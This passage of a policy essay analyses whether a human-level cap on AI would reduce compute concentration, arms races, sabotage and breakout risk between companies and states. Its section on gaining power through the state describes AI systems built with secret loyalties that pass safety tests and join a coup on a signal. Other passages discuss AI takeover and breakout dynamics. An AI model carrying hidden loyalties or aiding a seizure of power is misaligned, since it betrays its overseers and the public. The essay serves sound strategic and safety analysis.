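| Oracle | Just over 1 million | No estimate |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Most of what it uses | 0.6 million |

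These estimates are quite uncertain, particularly for Google's developers, who might have had anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI therefore used about 11 per cent of those running, and the five developers for which there are estimates used less than 40 per cent between them.

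OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of one SpaceXAI data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. A company that rents its compute would struggle to dominate others, because the owners could let its contracts expire and use the chips themselves. Google owns a large amount of compute, but its AI developers can't use all of it, because about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business.

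These shares could change quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80 per cent within five years. At the same rates, OpenAI alone would go from 11 per cent to more than half in a little over five years. But world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued and OpenAI still quadrupled its compute every year, it would need about eight years to reach half.

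Either pace would be hard to sustain. Once a few companies use most of the world's compute, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so half of the new capacity would cost around $500 billion. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But raising enough to outbid every other buyer for years would be much harder than funding the next few data centres.

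If AI never exceeds human ability, the company would also have less reason to outbid its competitors for chips. Davidson supposed that a leader with superior algorithms could afford more chips because it would get more out of each one. If all AI workers are equally able, a chip is worth about the same to every company, apart from differences in how efficiently each runs its software. A company that already owned nearly all the compute would be an exception, because it could charge monopoly prices for AI work, making the last few chips worth more to it than to a competitor. But chipmakers could raise their prices, and the company would have to keep buying to maintain its share. If it owned every AI chip today and bought no more, it would have only about 30 per cent of the total a year later.

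### Governments and suppliers

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a company can become dominant only if it gains power faster than the people it threatens can notice, organise and respond. If AI never exceeded human ability, the company would grow more slowly, while courts and governments would work at least as fast as they do now.

Antitrust law is the slowest of the government's tools. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but not to gain or keep one by unfairly shutting out competitors, and the government can sue to stop mergers that would reduce competition. The government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. A similar case would be useless against a company that needed only nine months to gain a decisive advantage, but might succeed against one that needed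 nine years or more. Davidson expects the company to fight in court, lobby hard and try to make the government dependent on its services. Dependence would be harder to create if AI were capped at human ability, because officials could hire equally able AI workers from a competitor.

A government can nationalise a company much faster in an emergency. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, took control of the railways that December and returned them in 1920. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Davidson points out that a government would have strong national security reasons to step in, since the company's factories could also make weapons. However, nationalisation would only transfer the lead in compute to whoever controlled the government.

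Export rules could prevent an American company from acquiring enough physical capital by stopping it from combining its AI workers with foreign factories. The US government could forbid the company to send chips abroad or sell its AI there. Even if it allowed both, foreign governments could tax whatever the company produced in their countries. Some are also trying to depend less on American suppliers. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports an estimate that state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China increased fivefold between 2024 and 2025.

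Suppliers could demand a large share of the profits. Davidson's main example is the lithography company ASML. If the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the next one. Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the firm, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that this would be quick, because ASML keeps important knowledge on offline machines and in its employees' heads, and its factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build.

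Kokotajlo's reply depends mostly on the company's AI being much cleverer than ASML's staff. If AI never exceeded human ability, it wouldn't be, and ASML could soon find another customer with equally able AI. Google depends less on suppliers than its competitors do because it designs the chips that provide about three-quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* But it still needs other companies to manufacture those chips.

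### Gaining power through the state

A company's leaders could try to gain control of their government or borrow its powers, rather than trying to outgrow it. The East India Company did something similar. England helped it become powerful by giving it a monopoly on trade with Asia in 1600, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 and ruled much of India. But it could not stop Parliament from gradually taking away its trading monopolies, or the British Crown from taking over its territory in 1858 after a rebellion in India.

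Kokotajlo suggested a modern version in his exchange with Davidson. A leading AI company could persuade the government that the country's developers must merge their compute into one project to beat China, with fine print that put the company's own managers in charge. Such a merger could raise one group's share of the world's compute from about a tenth to as much as 72 per cent, the share in the United States. Under a cap, the company could not argue that its AI should run on most of the chips because it was the cleverest, but it could still argue that the country needed to pool them.

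Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a small group could seize power outright, even in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI replaced those people and obeyed only the head of government or a few commanders, nobody would be left to refuse. Human-level AI would be enough for this, although replacing soldiers would also take capable robots.

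The leaders of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into the systems they sell, so that a military AI could pass its safety tests and later take part in a coup. This doesn't require AI above human level either. People have spied on their own governments for decades without being caught, and an AI system might only need to hide its loyalty until it received a particular signal. The government would have its own human-level AI workers to look for hidden loyalties, but no one knows whether they would succeed.

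The cap matters most for the other danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, in which a few insiders have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Under the cap, AI would not have these abilities. Insiders could still secretly assign millions of AI workers to these tasks, but other companies and agencies would have equally capable AI workers. The cap would also make it easier to adopt one of the safeguards they recommend, which is to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, because the government would not have to accept worse AI from any of them.

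A coup of this kind would take far less compute than outgrowing the rest of the world. The American government employs roughly 3.5 million civilians and active-duty troops. On the earlier assumption that a million H100s can run 15 million AI workers, about 230,000 chips, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's working total, could run one AI worker for each of them. Each of the largest developers already has more chips than that. The group would still need the government's permission to put its AI in those jobs.

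If the coup succeeded, the group would control one country's compute, industry and armed forces, and would face the same nuclear-armed rivals as the previous government. But it might be better at keeping a lead. Davidson thinks a small group that had taken power with obedient AI would be more likely than an ordinary government to block trades that would spread its technology.

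## How a cap changes the incentive to race and to move first

Governments could race for compute because they expect it to give them a decisive advantage, even if it can't. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president during an imaginary crisis. In the scenario, China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work, within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government help. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

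Six exercises are weak evidence about real governments, but they are consistent with the fifth premise, that the urge to race depends on what leaders believe about arriving first. A cap at human-level ability should change that belief.

### Racing to a threshold and competing in quantity

If AI could go far beyond human ability, states might race to a threshold where the first to cross gains a decisive advantage and one that crosses a month later gets nothing. A cap that everyone expects to last removes this threshold. Once both states have human-level AI workers, each extra unit of compute adds a little more output and perhaps a little more power.

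Economists describe both situations with the same contest model. If two states spend c₁ and c₂ on compute, the first state's chance of winning is

c₁^r ÷ (c₁^r + c₂^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly a compute lead affects the chance of winning. If r is zero, compute makes no difference. As r rises, smaller leads become decisive, until the contest becomes a threshold race.

Each state gains from spending more as long as another dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. When two equal rivals each spend c, another dollar from one of them raises its chance of winning by r ÷ (4c). If the prize is worth V, both therefore stop at c = rV ÷ 4. The table uses a prize worth 100.

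| r | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Chance of winning with a 5:1 lead | Spending by each of two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 69% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 52% | 83% | 25 |
| 2 | 55% | 96% | 50 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 50 on average |

Spending doubles when r rises from 1 to 2, and at 2 the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. Neither gains from the extra spending, since each still has an even chance of winning. The formula fails above 2, because each side would lose money on average and do better by staying out. In the extreme case, rivals vary their spending unpredictably.

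Nobody has measured r for AI, but the findings on research and war suggest some values. For problems that need many independent attempts, r would be about 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work as much as in the earlier example, r could be closer to 0.5. Under Lanchester's square law, r would be about 2, but only if the leader can turn its extra AI workers into five times as many weapons. Feedback that widens a lead would raise r, and copying would lower it.

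Nuclear retaliation mainly reduces V, because it makes the largest prize, control over a nuclear-armed rival, almost impossible to win at any plausible ratio of compute. A cap could therefore cut spending by lowering both r and V. If r were 2 and the prize worth 100 without a cap, each side would spend 50. If the cap reduced r to 1 and the prize to 30, each would spend 7.5. The reduced prize of 30 is a guess, but even a large error would leave spending well below 50.

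Evidence from the AI market also points to a fairly low r. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the winner will take everything. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. On the programming tool Cursor, the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. Customers who switch this easily would probably treat equally able AI workers from different suppliers as interchangeable. But military power could depend more sharply on compute than market share does.

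Anthropic also thinks the word "race" is misleading, because there is no point at which one side has won for good. However, it expects a compute lead to compound through better algorithms. Under a cap, those algorithms could make AI workers cheaper to run, but not smarter.

### What the race models assume

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes a threshold. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be very powerful, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

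The other important quantity is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it does not care who wins. If teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

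With two such teams and μ equal to 1, the formula gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster when e is 1, 42 per cent when it is 0.5, and 10 per cent when it is 0.1. Adding teams usually raises the risk. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent at full enmity.

Knowing more about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 2, there is no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. States that can count each other's data centres would be closest to the last case.

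Armstrong and colleagues do not model compute, and the risk percentages they calculate depend on the first AI being overwhelmingly powerful. Under a shared human-level cap, the loser gets equally able AI a little later or has less of it. Enmity should therefore be lower, unless governments still believe that coming second would be fatal. The conclusion that fear of losing reduces caution still holds under the cap, but the percentages no longer apply.

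A more recent model, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), separates the reward for being first from the danger of hurrying. In the model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one reaches AGI first. That country receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, less than a half, of being first. Acceleration by either country subtracts c from what each receives, where c represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

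If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x) × (A − B) but also takes a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to be cautious and also stable for both to accelerate. Each country then needs to be confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

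For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 18, so a shared cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 produces a coordination game. If a cap reduces the difference between A and B from 60 to 20, the gain falls to 6, which should make caution easier. But AI of human ability is probably also less dangerous, and if the shared cost falls to 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The model alone is not enough to determine whether a cap reduces the gain or the shared cost more.

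Abraham and colleagues define AGI as AI that can replace human thought in most or all important work, so their result requires a sudden change with one winner but not strictly superhuman AI. Their repeated version is closer to a world with a cap. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries instead earn ordinary returns from their existing AI. Each earns C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F.

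Suppose each country promises to accelerate forever if the other ever does. With C at 3, D at 2, F at 5, a shared loss of 5 and the same gain of 18, this threat prevents acceleration when p is 0.9 but not when p is 0.5. A cap that will probably last is like a high p, because the great prize may never arrive and the ordinary returns matter more.

Restraint works at high p only if C is larger than D. This holds in a pure arms race, where both sides would gain by building less. But AI workers also design medicines, run companies and write software, so two states that build compute quickly may both become richer than two that hold back. If so, they have no shared reason to stop building and would have to agree instead on how to use the extra workers.

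### Building early

Limits on quality can shift competition to quantity, as happened after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty limited each new cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. The major navies then competed to build cruisers up to the permitted size. In 1930, a second treaty also limited how many of these cruisers Britain, the United States and Japan could have.

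The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the most detailed proposal for something like a human-level cap, anticipates this problem. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They pause in the mid-2030s at AI that matches top human experts, but the number of AI systems keeps growing, doubling once or twice a year according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

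Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains why a new arms race could start even if AI ability were capped. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage over China in ten years. The plan's designers evidently do not expect a cap on ability to end the competition by itself, so the plan also limits growth. Countries trade compute permits, hold their growth to one doubling a year, and confine AI-driven industry to special zones that the others can monitor.

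How much a state gains by building early depends on whether leads persist. If a lead in compute helps a state build more compute, the first chips are worth more than later ones, but if followers catch up in hardware, early chips give little lasting advantage. The incentive to build early is stronger if a state can quickly turn early compute into things that last longer, such as factories.

An expected agreement could also encourage a rush for chips. If negotiators are likely to base each country's quota on how many chips it already has, each country will want more before the talks begin.

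### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that expects to fall further behind may prefer to act now. Suppose the follower's compute disadvantage will grow from 2:1 to 5:1. Its chance of winning would fall from 33 to 17 per cent if r is 1, and from 41 to 31 per cent if r is 0.5. An attack that kept the ratio at 2:1 would be worth 10 to 17 per cent of the prize to the follower, before subtracting the expected damage from retaliation. If retaliation carried even a small chance of nuclear war, the attack would rarely be worthwhile.

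A country loses less by sabotaging a rival when the sabotage is harder to detect. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in a single round, sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

A simple example shows how this can happen. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Root.) Both economies would grow by 5 per cent without sabotage. Sabotage lowers the attacker's growth by one percentage point and the victim's by four. A government that cares only about its own growth gains nothing from sabotage. But if it minds each point of its rival's growth half as much as it values a point of its own, the rival's four-point loss is worth two points of its own growth, more than the one it gives up. Both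 governments then attack, and neither economy grows.

A state worries more about a rival's growth if it expects the rival to turn that growth into power. A cap that made such power slower to gain and more limited would make sabotage less attractive. Root finds that sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike make competition worse. Wonder weapons seem less likely if AI never exceeds human ability, although human scientists invented the atomic bomb. Root also finds that accumulating dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology, could make cooperation possible. A cap would also weaken that incentive to cooperate.

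His finding on repeated play differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, whose players can sustain restraint by threatening future punishment. Repetition helps only if the punishment is credible and both sides can see who broke the agreement. Covert sabotage makes violations hard to identify, because the victim may not know whether its data centre was attacked or had an accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should try. The methods could range from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

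The proposal is mainly about superintelligence, where one project might change the balance of power and a delay of a few months could matter. Under a cap, it is much less clear what would justify an attack. A rival that builds 10 per cent more data centres than last year has not obviously made a bid for dominance, even if it does the same the next year. A follower that attacks too early starts a conflict over ordinary economic growth, but if it waits for clear evidence, the leader may already be too strong.

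Sabotage would also have to continue indefinitely, because a state whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year would recover from losing half of it in about nine months, provided its chip suppliers survive. If two states destroy equal amounts of each other's compute, the one with more gains a larger relative lead. By the earlier estimates, the United States has the equivalent of about 12.3 million H100s and China about 1.7 million. If each destroyed a million of the other's, the American lead would rise from about 7:1 to 16:1.

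In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. A state races because it believes that superintelligence would let it overpower its rivals. If this is true, the race is also extremely dangerous, because rivals have a strong reason to attack first, the developers may lose control of the system, and whoever controls it could escape democratic checks at home. They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer restraint if it could rely on the other to hold back too. This is much like the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe.

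The argument that racing is self-defeating might not persuade a government that believes it can control superintelligence and get there before anyone reacts. The argument is also weaker under a cap, because a larger share of world trade or more influence over non-nuclear states could be worth competing for without threatening a major rival's survival. Such a race could be wasteful, but it would not necessarily be self-defeating.

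Some researchers recommend limiting the damage a leader could do instead of threatening to stop the leader. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry and prepare for rivals' new weapons without trying to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals would suit a world with a cap, though neither depends on one. In the contest model, making a state harder to harm lowers r, which gives both sides less reason to spend.

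The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a paper collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development could make the balance between rivals more stable. This might be true if governments fear an unknown technology more than a familiar one. Under a technical cap, both sides would learn sooner that nothing stronger than human-level AI was possible. Reaching human level would be much less reassuring if the cap were only a promise not to build anything stronger.

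### How a stock of compute speeds up a breakout

If a state broke an agreed cap, the threshold race would resume. It would be faster than the race the agreement had stopped, because the more compute states accumulate while observing the cap, the faster they can break out.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how compute growth would shorten an intelligence explosion in the AI 2040 scenario. In that scenario, states restrict software progress from about 2030, but the world's compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

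Under the same rule, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute takes about three times as long to break out. To finish first, it has to start earlier, and the head start it needs gets shorter as both sides accumulate compute.

| Compute, compared with 2030 | Time for the leader to break out | Time for a rival with a fifth of the compute | Head start the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 year | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
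| 100 times | 15 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| 10,000 times | 14 hours | 43 hours | 29 hours |

The rival would have to hide a breakout for more than two years with 2030 levels of compute, but for only a month with 100 times as much. So as the stock of compute grows, the leader's 5:1 advantage protects it less, and both sides gain more from moving first. The figures in the last row are a very long extrapolation, and experiments or hardware faults could easily take longer than a few hours. But the trend doesn't depend on those figures being exact.

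In AI 2040, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. The forbidden algorithms would accumulate along with compute, and, as Forethought points out, a state that broke the agreement could use them all at once. During the 2030s, more countries and companies would also gain enough compute to attempt a breakout.

If the cap is technical, nobody can prepare for a breakout because nobody knows how to exceed human ability, but AI workers could still search for a way. The state with more AI workers would probably find one first, and its stock of compute would then let it use the discovery quickly. A state that expected such a discovery would keep racing even if the cap had held for decades.

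If only one state observes a cap, its rival is already free to build better AI and needs no breakout. A large stock of compute is insurance for the restrained state, because that state can abandon the cap and catch up faster, provided it notices the danger before the rival's AI becomes too strong.

### Deterring a breakout

AI 2040 tries to prevent breakouts by giving each side the power to destroy the other's compute. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If either state breaks the agreement, the other can stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

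A violation would have to be detected very quickly. Forethought warns that a delay of several days could be too long, because the violator might finish its new AI or copy it elsewhere before losing its chips. The violator could also disable the shutdown system in advance and use troops to defend its data centres.

The victim might not carry out the threat either. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back from attacking first, while this agreement requires a state to attack first after a violation and then lose its own data centres too. The state would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy, because otherwise the violator could quickly replace its chips.

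China would have an additional reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because doing so could leave it further behind. Under the plan, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040, China has 20 per cent and other countries have the rest. Each country also keeps in storage as much compute as it had before the agreement, when the United States had 80 per cent and China had 8. Destroying the active data centres would leave only this stored compute, increasing the American lead over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems might carry out the threat without human approval, but this would risk a disastrous error.

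Hidden chips are a smaller problem, at least at first. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A state that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion with them. Better algorithms could shorten that time, which is one reason AI 2040 aims to finish its safety work by about 2040.

### Whether a lead buys time for caution

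Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make AI development safer. If Chinese companies are close behind, American companies may release models before testing them properly, and governments may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities.

The race models partly support this. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues where teams know each other's capabilities, doubling the leader's margin doubles its safety level, up to the maximum. The contest model gives a similar result. With r at 1 and a prize worth 100, two equal rivals each spend 25. If one has to pay five times as much for each unit of compute, both spend about 14, because the follower's money buys less compute and the leader can stay ahead while spending less.

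But both models have only one decision-maker on the leading side. American companies also compete with each other, and a national lead of two years doesn't protect a company from a domestic rival two months behind. The government would have to slow all of them together, and it might be no more willing to do that after spending years telling them to stay ahead.

Under a cap, a lead in ability gives the leader extra time only until the follower also reaches human level. After that, the leader still has more AI workers and could use some of them for caution. If it had 15 million AI workers and its rival had 3 million, it could assign half to checking the others' work, and the other half would still outnumber the rival's workers 2.5 to 1. The argument that a lead leaves room for caution may be more useful under a cap when applied to compute rather than ability, because the leader could keep up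 these checks for as long as its compute lead lasted.

The follower's caution also matters under a cap, because both countries would run millions of AI workers, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a test by an American government centre, cited by Anthropic, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A lead might make the United States more careful without making Chinese systems any safer.

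Efforts to extend a lead could make cooperation harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that aggressive American attempts to slow China's AI development risk causing a conflict and prevent progress towards a global safety framework. China might reasonably suspect that a proposal for joint limits is another attempt to keep it behind.

### Bargaining over a cap between unequal rivals

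Under a human-level cap alone, the follower could still improve its position by building more compute. But if China accepted a cap while the United States kept its export controls, China would give up the chance to overtake by building more capable AI while the controls limited how many AIs it could run. It would therefore be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the controls worked.

States have sometimes accepted such terms. The 1922 naval treaty limited American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American total and settled for 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The arrangement lasted until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. A weaker AI power might accept a smaller share if it received something valuable in return, but it could leave once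 the terms no longer suited it.

AI 2040 describes an agreement between the United States and China that offers China a lot. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, move existing ones to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the limit on AI ability at the same time. Researchers publish their methods, so China catches up in software as well. Astral Codex Ten reports that the scenario's designers consider Chinese agreement plausible partly because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

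In the contest model with r at 1, China has a 9 per cent chance of beating the United States if it has a 10:1 disadvantage in compute, and a 36 per cent chance with the shares that AI 2040 expects in 2040. If China thought it could narrow the gap to 2:1 without an agreement, it would expect a 33 per cent chance, so it would reject a deal that froze the 10:1 ratio but might accept AI 2040's terms.

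The same terms would reduce the United States' chance from 91 to 64 per cent. It might agree because it feared losing control of superintelligence, or that China would build it first. If the cap were a technical limit, neither danger would exist, and the United States would have much less reason to share its compute. So the states most willing to accept an equal division are those that believe the cap could fail.

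Forethought worries that if the agreement collapsed after China had caught up, China might win the race that followed, because it would have nearly as much compute as the United States, access to the same algorithms and a larger industrial base. Forethought still judges that the plan reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance. It leans towards the opposite kind of pause, in which states stop building compute and chip factories while software improves slowly. This would leave less hardware for a breakout and would be easier to reverse, but software is easier to steal than hardware. If the pause froze each country's share of compute at its current level, China would have little reason to accept it.

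The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it covers in detail how governments would see each other's compute but gives them no real procedures for making decisions together. This is a serious gap if the two sides disagree about when to raise the cap or how much compute each may add. The ability to destroy each other's data centres could prevent some violations, but it would not give them a way to settle ordinary disputes.

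Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's own designers give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he said the scenario should have included serious American regulation before any agreement with China. He thinks China would be more likely to join rules that the United States already followed, and that American voters want such rules anyway. He also expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. That could delay more capable Chinese AI, but it would not stop China from building more chips.
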